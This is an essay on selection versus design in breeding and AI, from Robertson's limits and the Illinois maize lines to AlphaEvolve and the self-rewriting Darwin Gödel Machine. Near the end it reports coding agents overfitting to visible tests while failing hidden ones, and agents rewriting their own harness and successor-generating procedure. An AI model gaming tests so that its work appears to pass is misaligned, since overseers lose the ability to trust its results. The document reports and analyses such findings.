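In breeding, the stock can limit how far selection goes. The geneticist Alan Robertson worked out this limit in *A Theory of Limits in Artificial Selection* (1960). In a small population, some genetic variants disappear in every generation because the animals that carry them happen not to pass them on. The loss depends on the effective population size, N_e, which is roughly the number of parents, adjusted for some contributing more offspring than others. On average, chance removes a fraction 1/(2N_e) of the genetic variation in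 each generation.

If the first generation of selection brings a gain of R, the next brings about R × (1 − 1 ÷ 2N_e), and so on. These shrinking gains add up to

total response = 2N_e × R

and half of the total comes within about 1.4N_e generations. The imaginary herd that gained three points a generation could gain about 300 points altogether if N_e were 50, with half of them in the first 70 generations. A breeder who keeps only the very best animals gains more at first, but she also has fewer parents, which lowers the limit.

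Dividing the stock into isolated families can also limit how far selection gets. In simulated soybean breeding, *Strategies to Assure Optimal Trade-Offs Among Competing Objectives* reports that isolated families stalled, on average, at 16.5 per cent of the potential present in the founding plants, compared with 58 per cent for a single population. Families that exchanged some plants did as well as the single population.

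Robertson's formula assumes that selection on each gene is weak, that the effects of genes add up and that no new mutations occur. The longest test of limits to selection began in 1896, when the chemist Cyril Hopkins started selecting maize at the University of Illinois. He analysed 163 ears of a variety called Burr's White and founded four lines, which he selected for high oil, low oil, high protein and low protein in the kernels. For most of the experiment, the breeders kept about one ear in five. *From Means to QTL* (Dudley, 2007) reviews the first century, and *Phenotypic Response to Selection for Protein in Maize Kernels* (Heller, 2018) covers the experiment up to 2017.

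| Line | Share of the kernel at the start | After about 100 generations | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| High oil | 4.7% | 22% | Still rising at generation 100, but no higher ten years later |
| Low oil | 4.7% | About 1% | No progress after generation 76 |
| High protein | 11% | 27% | No clear rise since 1978, according to Heller |
| Low protein | 11% | About 4% | No progress after generation 76 |

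The low-oil and low-protein lines could hardly go any lower. Oil content fell below what the instruments could detect, and the seeds of both lines germinated poorly, so natural selection was probably counteracting the breeders' selection. Lack of variation was not the obvious cause of the limit, because oil and protein rose again in plants from the low lines when researchers reversed the direction of selection after 48 generations.

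The high-oil line went further than Robertson's simple formula allows. The inbreeding Dudley reports at generation 70 implies an effective population size of about 22 or less. Oil rose by about 0.22 percentage points a generation at first, so the formula gives a limit of about 9.7 points (44 × 0.22). The actual gain was nearly 18 points.

Dudley discusses four possible reasons. Many of the useful gene variants were uncommon in 1896, so variation could grow for a while as selection made them more common. Genes also interact, so one that made no difference in the original plants may matter once others have changed. New mutations may have added variation. The environment also changed, at least for protein. After the breeders began using nitrogen fertiliser in generation 53, the high-protein line gained 2.6 grams per kilogram per generation instead of 1.4. Presumably some plants had genes for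 making more protein but had lacked the nitrogen to do it.

The high-protein line later stalled, which Robertson's theory doesn't explain. Heller found no upward trend over about 40 years, yet the plants varied as much as ever and their seeds grew well. When breeders selected plants from generation 100 for low protein, protein fell readily. The date of the stall is uncertain, because Dudley reports a rise between generations 67 and 99 in trials that compared them directly, and the measuring instruments changed several times. Still, the line seems to have stopped with plenty of variation left. Limited room in the kernel may be the cause. As protein rose, starch fell from 33 to 23 per cent of the kernel, and a seed needs starch to grow.

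Other experiments have stalled much sooner. *Phenotypic and transcriptional response to selection for alcohol sensitivity in Drosophila melanogaster* describes fruit flies that researchers bred to resist alcohol or succumb to it. After 25 generations, the resistant flies lasted about 16 minutes longer in alcohol vapour than the sensitive ones, but ten more generations added almost nothing. Mice bred for running in wheels or for building nests stopped responding after 20 to 25 generations. According to *An integrative genomic analysis of the Longshanks selection experiment*, this may have been because natural selection acted in the opposite direction. The Longshanks mice, bred for longer shinbones from only 14 to 16 pairs per generation, were still improving steadily after 17 generations.

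Running out of variation may stop selection only temporarily. *Limits to the Rate of Adaptive Substitution in Sexual Populations* notes that even completely uniform populations respond to selection after a delay, once new mutations have appeared.

A neural network could run out of variation too. *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI* (Erden and Faltings, 2025) treats the network's random starting weights as a pool of variation, like a breeder's founding stock. Gradient descent strengthens the useful patterns among them and weakens the rest, but it cannot replenish the pool without disturbing what the network has already learned.

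Erden and Faltings argue this point, but *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare and colleagues, 2024) had already reported something like it in experiments. The researchers trained a network on a long series of tasks, each of which involved telling two kinds of photograph apart. Its accuracy fell from 89 per cent on an early task to 77 per cent on the 2,000th, about as good as a much simpler kind of network. The network stayed able to learn if the researchers kept resetting a few of its least-used neurons to random values, which restored the variety that selection had used up, as mutation does in a herd.

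Something similar happens when developers train a language model by scoring several of its answers to each problem. As the better answers become more likely, the answers also become more alike, and the checker has less to choose between. Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that a simple formula describes the trade:

score = b − a × e^H

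Here H is the entropy, which measures how varied the model's word choices are, and a and b are constants that depend on the model and the data. If a were 10 and b were 70, a model with an entropy of 1 would score about 43. It could never score more than 60, because entropy can't fall below zero. Cui and colleagues got past such ceilings by limiting how much training could change the small share of words that reduced entropy fastest. The ceiling was therefore specific to one training method, and they could predict it early in training.

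### A score that points the wrong way

Even a search with plenty of variation and no traps can miss its goal if the evaluator measures the wrong thing. Tryon's rats became good at one maze without becoming smarter. *Recurrent Selection for Transgene Activity Levels in Maize* describes a similar accident. Breeders selected for the activity of an inserted gene but ended up selecting for one of the plant's own genes, which had the same genetic switch.

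Two researchers at the University of Sussex, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. A program tried random connections between transistors and kept the ones whose output was closest to that signal. The resulting circuit passed the test, but the researchers could find nothing in it that oscillated. According to How We Get To Next's *Superintelligence Now!*, the circuit was working as a radio, picking up waves from nearby computers and using the tracks on its circuit board as an aerial. It would presumably have failed in a room without those computers.

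Selecting on a proxy can also keep a search from reaching the best score on that proxy. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley showed this with simulated robots in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011). A small neural network had to steer each robot through a maze. An evolutionary algorithm bred the networks, and its ordinary version favoured those whose robots finished closest to the exit. In the harder of two mazes, a robot that headed for the exit ended up in a blind alley near it, so it first had to move away from the exit to get out of the maze.

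Lehman and Stanley then rewarded novelty instead of progress. Each robot's score was the average distance from where it finished to the nearest places where others had finished. A robot that finished in a dead end where others had already finished scored badly, even if the exit was just behind the wall. The algorithm had no information about which robots were closer to the exit, but once robots had reached all the easy places, a robot had to reach somewhere new to score well.

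In the hard maze, rewarding novelty produced a solution in 39 of 40 runs. Rewarding progress did so in only 3, no better than choosing parents at random, which succeeded in 4. Both rewards worked in the easier maze, but rewarding progress took about 56,000 tests on average, compared with about 18,000 for novelty.

Selecting for novelty worked partly because the maze was small and closed. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall, robots could count as novel by wandering off in endless new directions, and the method rarely found the exit. The choice to compare robots by where they finished also mattered. If the researchers had compared how often the robots turned left, selecting for novelty might not have produced anything useful. Choosing a good measure of novelty therefore takes some understanding of the problem, though less than choosing a good measure of progress. Later researchers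 combined the two in methods that keep the best variant of each distinct kind.

### Pictures that nobody was looking for

Stanley's group had seen the same pattern on Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A small neural network drew each picture by computing the brightness or colour of each point from its position. A visitor picked the pictures she liked from a screen of variants, and the program altered their networks to make the next screen. She could publish the result for other visitors to breed further.

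Visitors bred recognisable skulls, butterflies and cars, mostly without intending to. Stanley got his car from a picture of an alien's face, after the eyes had moved down and started to look like wheels. Nobody selecting pictures for their likeness to a car would have chosen that face.

Brian Woolley and Stanley tested this in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation* (2011). They used an evolutionary algorithm to try to reproduce pictures that visitors had bred, rewarding likeness to the target. The algorithm used the same kind of network and the same kinds of change as the visitors' breeding, and it had tens of thousands of generations, far more than the visitors had used. It still usually failed to reproduce the more distinctive pictures. The early ancestors of a skull picture don't look like a skull, so a search that rewards likeness discards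 them.

Picbreeder is good evidence that a fixed target can block a search, but weaker evidence that a search without one will produce what a developer needs. Visitors remember the skulls and forget the thousands of blobs that led nowhere. The evaluators were people, who could recognise interesting shapes in pictures that no simple formula would have scored highly. Someone who needs a picture of a particular bridge can't get it by waiting to see what turns up.

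### The same picture from different networks

The pictures later led to a claim about what goes on inside networks. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley (2025) rewrote a few Picbreeder networks, including the one that draws the skull, in a standard layered form. They then used gradient descent to train networks with the same layout to draw the same pictures. The trained networks reproduced the pictures almost perfectly.

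The two networks were very different inside. Each neuron responds to position, so the researchers could display its responses as a picture. In the bred network, these pictures showed sensible parts of the design, such as its left-right symmetry, and changing a single weight could open and close the skull's mouth while leaving the rest intact. In the trained network, the pictures showed a jumble of patterns, and changing a weight usually distorted the whole image. Kumar and colleagues called this a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because the network represents one idea, such as symmetry, in several unconnected places, and entangled because ideas that should be separate affect each other.

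They suggested that large AI models may have the same fault, which may make them worse at learning new things and at being creative. If so, benchmark scores wouldn't reveal the fault, because two networks can give identical answers while one is much easier to build on.

The comparison doesn't isolate gradient descent as the cause. Picbreeder's visitors saw a screen of altered versions at every step, so they tended to keep networks whose small changes gave interesting results. Most altered versions of a tangled network would have been ugly, and visitors would have stopped choosing them. The trained networks only had to match one picture, so training didn't favor networks that were easy to alter. Woolley and Stanley had found that evolution towards a fixed target also produced needlessly complicated networks when it succeeded, which suggests that the fixed target matters at least as much as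 the method.

A large model also learns from trillions of words instead of a single picture, which may force it to find ideas it can reuse. Gradient descent can produce tidy solutions. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to add numbers as on a clock face with 113 hours. It first memorised the examples. After much more training, with constant pressure towards smaller weights, it learned to treat the numbers as rotations and combine them, a method the researchers could write down in a few lines.

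Huh and colleagues (2024) are more optimistic about large models in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They found that as models improve, the inputs one model represents as similar increasingly match those another does, even when one learned from text and the other from images. But two networks could both represent a skull as similar to a face and still differ in how easily someone could alter them to open the skull's mouth. To test Kumar and colleagues' hypothesis, researchers would need to make small changes to large models and measure how much else changes.

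### Improving what nobody understands

If a successful network's internal structure is tangled, its makers may be unable to improve it further. Steve Jurvetson expected this problem in all evolved systems and called it "subsystem inscrutability" in a 2006 essay for MIT Technology Review. He argued that engineers can't easily use their knowledge of design to improve the inside of an evolved system, because they can't tell where one part ends and the next begins. He also argued that they can't move parts between evolved systems, and that taking one system apart wouldn't help much with the next. He thought understanding an evolved AI might take as much effort as explaining the human brain. He concluded that design and evolution are "divergent paths", so someone who starts down one can't easily cross to the other.

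Researchers have since made some progress in finding the parts. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton et al., 2024) describes how researchers at Anthropic separated the activity inside one of the company's language models into millions of patterns, many with a recognisable meaning. One pattern was active when the text concerned the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers strengthened it, the model mentioned the bridge in almost every answer and even described itself as the bridge.

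In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues, also at Anthropic, traced how another model got from a question to an answer. To add 36 and 59, the model used one group of patterns to estimate the total and another to work out the last digit. Nobody had designed this division of labour, but the researchers could identify it and test it by interfering with the parts. They said their methods gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even in those cases the methods explained only part of what the model was doing.

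Engineers may be able to find a part of a model and still be unable to redesign it. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that patterns of this kind were worse than a much simpler technique at detecting harmful intentions in users' requests. Jurvetson was too pessimistic about identifying the parts of an evolved system, but even with these studies, engineers are a long way from improving a model as they would improve a bridge or an ordinary program.

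He was more clearly wrong about moving parts between systems. Ilharco and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, took a trained model and gave it extra training on one task. They then subtracted the old weights from the new ones:

task vector = weights after extra training − weights before

Adding this list of differences to the original model gave it the new skill. Adding two lists gave it both skills, usually with only a small loss in each, and subtracting a list weakened a skill. The researchers didn't need to know what any of the numbers meant. But the method depends on the models having a common ancestor, just as breeders can cross two kinds of dog but not a dog and a cat. In unrelated networks, numbers at the same position in the list can have entirely different roles, so Jurvetson's warning still largely applies to them.

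Developers could also select for networks that are easier to understand. Gao and colleagues (2025), at OpenAI, did this in *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* by training small language models with nearly all their weights fixed at zero. For a set of simple tasks, the part of the network that performed the task was about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model of similar ability, and the researchers could trace some of these parts from beginning to end. But such models need far more computing than ordinary ones to reach the same ability.

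A developer who doesn't understand a model can still get a better one by training it further, or by changing the data, the size or the learning rule and training another. Neither requires access to the parts that Jurvetson thought would stay closed. With further training, though, a network that learns a new task tends to lose old ones. Erden and Faltings regard this as a basic flaw of current methods, because developers have to keep mixing in old examples, and the store of examples grows as the system learns. Training another model from the start avoids this problem, but the developer has to pay for all the old learning again. For a developer who relies on selection, a model that nobody understands is therefore an expense, but it is a dead end only if the next round of training costs more than anyone will pay or brings no further gain.

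## Could today's whole approach to AI be a dead end?

If one model falls short, a developer can train another, but that doesn't help if every model of the same kind falls short. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who began criticising AI research in 1965, thought the whole field had this problem. When researchers reported steady progress towards human-level intelligence, he compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree had made progress towards a flight to the moon. The monkey does get closer as it climbs, but it can't reach the moon by climbing trees.

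Dreyfus was criticizing researchers who wrote rules for computers to follow. Brey (2001) explains in *Hubert Dreyfus, Critic of Artificial Intelligence* that they assumed a computer's logical operations could imitate thought. Dreyfus accepted that people might build an artificial mind from parts sufficiently like our own. Engineers eventually got computers to hold a conversation by training neural networks on text, not by writing more rules, so he seems to have been right about the rule-writing approach. That work was still useful, because programs that follow logical rules now check proofs that AI systems write.

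### Ideas that suit the machines

A research field also works by selection, since researchers try many ideas and build on the ones that score well. Hooker (2020) argued in *The Hardware Lottery* that the scores depend heavily on the available computers and software. An idea wins the "hardware lottery" if it succeeds because it suits them rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

Neural networks lost this lottery for decades. Researchers had most of the necessary methods by the end of the 1980s, including backpropagation, which Hooker traces to 1963. But training a deep network takes a huge number of multiplications, and ordinary processors at the time handled instructions one after another. Graphics chips, made for video games, can do many multiplications at once, and researchers began using them for neural networks in the 2000s. In 2012 a team at Google used 16,000 processor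 cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team solved the same task with two cores and four graphics chips.

Now that neural networks dominate AI, companies design chips for them, which makes other approaches expensive to try. Hooker's example is the capsule network, a design meant to recognise objects from any angle. It runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on chips specialised for standard networks. Developing a new chip typically cost $30–80 million and took two to three years. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same worry about transformers, the architecture behind most language models. Chips that suit transformers may lead researchers to neglect text diffusion, in which a program drafts a whole passage and then refines it.

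A field can get stuck this way at a local optimum, like the woman whose gauge scored two switches as a pair. A new idea does badly on old chips, and nobody will pay for new chips until the idea does well. Hooker admits this is hard to show in any particular case, because nobody can rerun history with different hardware.

Hooker also compared AI research to building "a ladder to the moon", but she was thinking of the cost. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. Suppose a company trains a model for 100 days on 250,000 chips that each draw a kilowatt. The run uses 600 million kilowatt-hours, as much as about 114,000 human brains use in their first 30 years. However, the company can then run as many copies as it has computers for, whereas every person has to learn from the beginning.

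### Sutton: no learning from consequences

Richard Sutton won the 2024 Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. He made his case against language models in *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

Sutton said that a language model learns what a person would say in a given situation, but not what will happen as a result. Once it is in use, it gets no feedback on whether an answer was right, and it doesn't learn from a surprising reply. A squirrel tries things, sees what follows and adjusts throughout its life. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton had argued that AI methods built on human knowledge eventually lose to general methods that make better use of growing computing power. He expected the same to happen to language models, which use enormous amounts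 of computing but depend on a finite supply of human-written text.

Patel asked why developers couldn't start with a language model and then train it with rewards. This had already produced models that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that mathematics is different, because a computer can work out the consequences of mathematical assumptions but has to learn the consequences of actions in the physical world from experience. He agreed that starting from human knowledge needn't do harm in principle, but said that in practice researchers become attached to it and others overtake them.

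In July 2026 Sutton founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. They want to build AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). Sutton's proposed design would set its own sub-problems and learn skills for solving them. He admitted that he couldn't build it yet and said human-level AI might take 5, 10 or even 20 years (胡, 2026, *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿*). In an interview with the Chinese journalist 金 (2026, *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿*), he said much of the energy computers waste goes to moving data between memory and processor, and called for machines that leave the data in place. The success of his approach may therefore also depend on whether suitable hardware is available.

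### LeCun: no model of the physical world

Yann LeCun, who shared an earlier Turing Award for work on neural networks, has a different complaint. He argues that text leaves out most of what a child learns by watching things fall, roll and break. He says a machine needs a "world model" to plan, which predicts how the machine's actions would change the world.

LeCun has also argued that language models are bound to go wrong in long answers, because they write one piece of text at a time. If each piece has a probability e of taking the answer irretrievably off course, the chance that an answer of n pieces is still correct is

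(1 − e)^n

With an error rate of one in a thousand, an answer of 10,000 pieces would have about one chance in 22,000 of being right.

In 2025 LeCun's group at Meta released V-JEPA 2, a world model trained on more than a million hours of video. After further training on less than 62 hours of robot recordings, it could guide robot arms in unfamiliar laboratories to pick up and place objects. LeCun then left Meta and founded a company to develop world models. At Davos in January 2026 he still said that language models would never reach humanlike intelligence (Fortune, 2026). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said at the same meeting that current systems were "nowhere near" it.

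Sutton and LeCun don't entirely agree about what should replace language models. Sutton has criticised world models that merely simulate physics in detail. He thinks a useful model should predict things such as whether taking a certain job would make you happy. His criticism may not apply to LeCun's models, which predict more abstractly, but they are still mostly about the physical world.

### What the AAAI survey asked

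The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed 475 people for a report on the future of AI research. When asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to produce artificial general intelligence, 76 per cent answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* presented this as a judgment on language models.

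The question didn't mention language models or dead ends. Someone could doubt that scaling would be enough and still expect current methods to succeed with a modest addition. The respondents also weren't a random sample of AI researchers. About two-thirds worked mainly in universities, 19 per cent in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. They could choose which topics to answer questions about, so the 76 per cent may not be a share of all 475. For example, only 31 per cent answered the questions on robots and other AI with bodies.

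According to The Decoder, the report found that current systems struggled with long-term planning, couldn't learn continuously and couldn't remember particular events as people do. Stuart Russell, who helped to organise the report, had a complaint closer to Dreyfus's. In remarks to New Scientist quoted by Futurism, he said that vast investments in scaling without a comparable effort to understand the results had always seemed "misplaced" to him. But selection can succeed without that understanding, so his complaint alone doesn't show that scaling will fail.

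### The record of 2026

In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would solve an open mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published what seems to be a solution to one of those problems, about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, though formal validation could take several years. By October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

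AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, also improved quickly. METR measures them by how long the tasks they can complete would take a skilled person. In November 2025 a leading OpenAI model succeeded half the time on tasks of about 2 hours 42 minutes, according to Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?*. By April 2026 the best systems had reached three hours at a much stricter success rate of 80 per cent. By late 2026 agents often finished programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

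Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, had underestimated AI progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd had expected faster progress than most forecasters, but he still predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94 per cent in September.

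The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives nearly the opposite impression. Of the five predictions it had settled by August 2026, four were wrong, all because they overestimated AI. But the ledger collects the "loudest" predictions, such as one that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Todd covered a much wider range of forecasters, so his result is better evidence of what informed people expected. He also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on jobs or economic output so soon.

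### Which objections survive?

LeCun's formula fails because it assumes mistakes are permanent. An agent that writes a faulty program can run it, read the error message and fix it. If the agent couldn't correct its mistakes, it would almost never finish a day's work, which takes far more than 10,000 pieces of text.

The record also contradicts part of Sutton's case. *强化学习之父* (金, 2026) reports a July 2026 speech in which he said that training on human data had reached its limit and couldn't generate new knowledge. A proof of an open problem is new knowledge. Sutton could answer that developers also train these models with rewards, the method he recommends. But the rewards worked well on top of a language model, the starting point he had warned against. His exception for mathematics limits this objection, since a computer can check a proof without waiting for anything to happen in the world.

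Forecasting is a better test of Sutton's claim that language models can't predict what will happen. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of AI forecasters trailed a team of professionals by about 20 points per question. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that by summer 2026 the gap was 0.26 points, too small to distinguish from chance. The best of these systems usually add specialised software to a language model, though Scott Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general models are only about six months behind. Language models can evidently support good predictions about the world. But Sutton also wanted a system that changes when its prediction turns out to be wrong, and a good forecasting score doesn't show that the model has changed.

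So his objection about learning after deployment still holds. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he said of language models, "Their weights never change." A model can save notes and read them later, but notes are a poor substitute for some kinds of learning, just as reading a diary of piano lessons doesn't teach someone to play the piano.

Developers can partly make up for this by training the next model on records of what went wrong. The company then learns every few months, even though no single model learns on the job. Javed objects that this still depends on people, asking who would produce the training data if all the engineers went on holiday. His objection no longer applies if AI systems can do the engineers' work, including deciding which data are worth training on. Sutton also thinks the technical obstacle is "totally curable". He and other researchers kept networks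 able to learn by resetting their least-used neurons, though these networks were far smaller than a large language model.

LeCun's point about the physical world also still holds, since success at mathematics is little evidence that a robot can tidy an unfamiliar kitchen. But this may not matter much for whether AI can build AI, because most AI research takes place on computers. A system could be very bad at physical tasks and still design or select its successor.

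### What would show a dead end?

If today's approach had stopped improving, more computing power, more data and new training methods would all add little, even on new tests. Older tests leave too little room for improvement. A model that scores 94 per cent on FrontierMath can gain only six more points, so a flat score there wouldn't show that progress had stopped. A year without progress wouldn't be conclusive either, since neural networks went through decades of disappointment before suitable chips arrived. The evidence would be stronger if a different approach also overtook language models with the same resources. No such stall or overtaking had happened by December 2026, though steady progress doesn't rule out a sudden stop.

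An approach could also keep improving but lack certain abilities, such as learning on the job. To test for this one, an employer could give a model and a new employee the same unfamiliar work for six months, without letting the developers retrain the model. Suppose the employee kept getting better while the model, even using notes it had kept, levelled off after a few weeks. If later models did better on every other test but levelled off just as early, the approach would lack the ability. If each new model kept learning for longer than the last, the approach would only be slow to acquire it.

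Patel expects a third outcome. In a later episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, he predicted that language models would reach human-level intelligence first and then build successors based on Sutton's ideas. He compared them to fossil fuels, which will run out but didn't leave civilisation on a "dead end track". Confirming his prediction would require a new kind of system that outperforms language models, and records showing that language models made an important contribution to its development, such as proposing the design or running the decisive experiments. If people would have developed the system just as quickly without language models, Dreyfus's monkey would be a better comparison than fossil fuels.

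The hardware lottery could delay such a replacement. Hooker observed that unusual chips need specialised software that few people can write. AI agents might make that software much cheaper, and they could also test more ideas that current chips run badly. But if the best idea needed a new kind of chip, somebody would still have to pay for the chip and wait for a factory to make it.

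## Are AI systems now building AI, and do they do it by design?

Patel's prediction assumes that AI systems can take over much of the work of AI researchers. In *AI-GAs* (2019), written before language models could write useful programs, the computer scientist Jeff Clune described two ways of doing that work. In the usual way, which he called "manual", researchers discover the building blocks of intelligence one at a time, and somebody later has to fit them together. He listed dozens of possible blocks, such as kinds of memory and methods of exploring. He expected fitting them together to be very hard, partly because a block may work well with some blocks and badly with others. Twenty blocks with two versions each would have as many combinations as the lock with 20 switches.

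The other way is to build an "AI-generating algorithm" that starts with almost nothing and learns the architecture, the learning rule and even the tasks to learn from. Clune pointed out that computer vision had already moved from features written by people to features learned by networks, and that natural selection had produced human minds without an engineer. He thought this approach would probably reach general AI first, though he was very unsure. He also expected that people wouldn't understand the resulting machine.

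The AI systems that now help to build AI don't fit well under either design or selection. They start from a language model trained on human writing, and they usually work on a part of the task that people have chosen. How much of the work is design, and whose design it is, depends on who proposes the changes, who sets the test, and whether anyone knows beforehand why the winning change will work.

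### A training rule written by GPT-4

Developers often give a language model extra training on pairs of answers, one that people preferred and one they rejected. A formula called a loss function turns each pair into a penalty, and gradient descent reduces the penalty. People had written the best-known loss functions by hand. In *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (2024), Lu, Chan and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4 write new loss functions.

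The researchers showed GPT-4 several existing formulas with their scores and asked for another, written as code. They checked that the code ran, used it to train a small language model, and scored that model on MT-Bench, a conversation test judged by GPT-4. They then gave GPT-4 the score and asked for the next formula. They tested about 100 formulas this way.

Let x measure how far training has moved the model towards the preferred answer and away from the rejected one. A standard formula, DPO, sets the penalty at log(1 + e^(−x)), which is 0.69 when x is 0 and 0.13 when x is 2. One of GPT-4's formulas, which the researchers named DiscoPOP, blends this with a second penalty:

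penalty = (1 − s) × log(1 + e^(−x)) + s × e^(−x)

Here s rises from 0 to 1 as x increases. The researchers analysed the formula after it had done well and were surprised that its curve changes which way it bends, unlike the curves of the usual handmade formulas.

Another of GPT-4's formulas had the highest MT-Bench score, 7.98 out of 10, ahead of DiscoPOP at 7.92 and DPO at 7.89. But on a second test, models trained with that formula beat the model they had started from in only 72 per cent of comparisons, compared with 79 per cent for both DPO and DiscoPOP. Against GPT-4's own answers, DiscoPOP won 13.2 per cent of the time and DPO 11.2 per cent, a gap that could be chance. Nobody had predicted which formula would do best. GPT-4 proposed the changes and people chose the tests, including the later ones on which the top MT-Bench scorer did worse.

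### AlphaEvolve

A year later Google DeepMind applied a similar loop to its own computing. *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system that stores programs. Two Gemini language models, a fast one for breadth and a stronger one for depth, rewrite some of the better programs. An automatic evaluator runs and scores the new versions, and the scores help determine which programs the models receive next.

AlphaEvolve found a faster way to divide up a large matrix multiplication used in training Gemini. This sped up the operation by 23 per cent and cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. The operation must therefore have taken up only about 5 per cent of the training time, which is the most that any speed-up of it could have saved. A program AlphaEvolve produced for scheduling work in data centres recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's computing power. In mathematics, AlphaEvolve found a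 way to multiply certain 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a 1969 method. It was also tested on more than 50 open problems, matching the best known answer on about 75 per cent of them and improving on it on 20 per cent.

By May 2026 Google was regularly using AlphaEvolve to design its AI chips. In Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, says the system proposed a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into the next generation of chips. The engineers presumably would not have predicted that it was a good idea, but they could still check that it gave the right results, as they had with an earlier circuit. Proving that a circuit is correct is much easier than proving that a mind is truthful, because engineers can specify exactly what the circuit should do.

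*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares AlphaEvolve's loop to natural selection, but the process is closer to breeding because a user normally supplies the evaluator. Writing a good evaluator can be the hard part. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics spent many months finding out which goals and constraints would lead it to valid solutions.

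### Better guesses than mutation

A random change to a working program usually breaks it. A language model trained on a lot of code can suggest changes that worked elsewhere, so the search wastes far fewer tests. In Luuk's formula, this raises β, the probability that the searcher picks a useful idea on purpose.

The proposals improve further if the model can investigate first. In *AgenticEvolve*, Peng, Lan and colleagues (2026) let an AI agent run experiments on a program between official tests and compared it with an otherwise identical system that couldn't. The experimenting agent produced better programs on two design tasks, and it matched the other system's final results with far fewer official tests. Both used similar amounts of computing power in total, since the experiments also required it. The agent's process resembles that of Turing's experimenter, who traces the cause of a weakness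 and then thinks of a change to fix it. An agent that does this successfully is designing part of the program, even though test results still determine whether that program is kept.

Many of the changes are much less thoughtful. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) examined 121 runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve. The most common edit adjusted a number in an existing program. Changes to a program's basic structure were less common but more likely to raise the score. About 30 per cent of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the run. Each run made 100 attempts, but the winning program was typically only four to six edits away from the starting program, so most attempts contributed nothing to it directly.

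Some winners had merely adapted to the test. Pelleriti and colleagues scored four systems' programs from a programming contest on tests the systems hadn't seen, and found that two of the systems had overfitted on at least 30 per cent of the problems. On one problem, two systems both raised their visible scores, but on the hidden tests one gained 1,606 rating points and the other lost 1,610.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

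AlphaEvolve improves whatever program its user supplies. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which the company Sakana AI built with Clune's laboratory in 2025, works on its own code. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical AI proposed by Jürgen Schmidhuber that changes itself only after proving that the change will help. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* explains that such proofs are impractical, so the new system tests changes instead. Selection in general avoids the limits set by the mathematical theorems in the same way.

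The machine is a programming agent made up of a language model and a harness, the ordinary code that lets the model open files, edit them and run programs. At each step the agent reads its own harness and writes an altered copy. The altered agent attempts a set of programming tasks, and the system archives it with its score. Later steps can start from any agent in the archive, including weak ones.

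The agents' score rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a test made from real software bugs, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on another test, Polyglot. The agents had given themselves better editing tools, a record of failed attempts and a routine for choosing among several solutions. They did much worse when the researchers prevented later versions from doing the rewriting, so some of the changes had apparently made the agents better at improving themselves. They also did worse without the archive. Some ancestors of the best agent scored lower than their parents, and a search that kept only the highest-scoring agent would have discarded them, much as the maze search discarded robots that moved away from the exit.

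The language model itself never changed. The better harness also helped when the researchers swapped in other models, which suggests that the agents had found generally useful tools. But people at other companies had built the model that supplied most of the ability, and rewriting the harness could not replace their work.

*Hyperagents* (2026) extends the idea to tasks other than programming and lets agents also rewrite the procedure that produces their next versions. In AIDE², another 2026 system, one agent rewrites the harness of a second agent that does research. The system keeps only changes that also work on tests held back from the search, as *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) describes.

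### Who marks the test?

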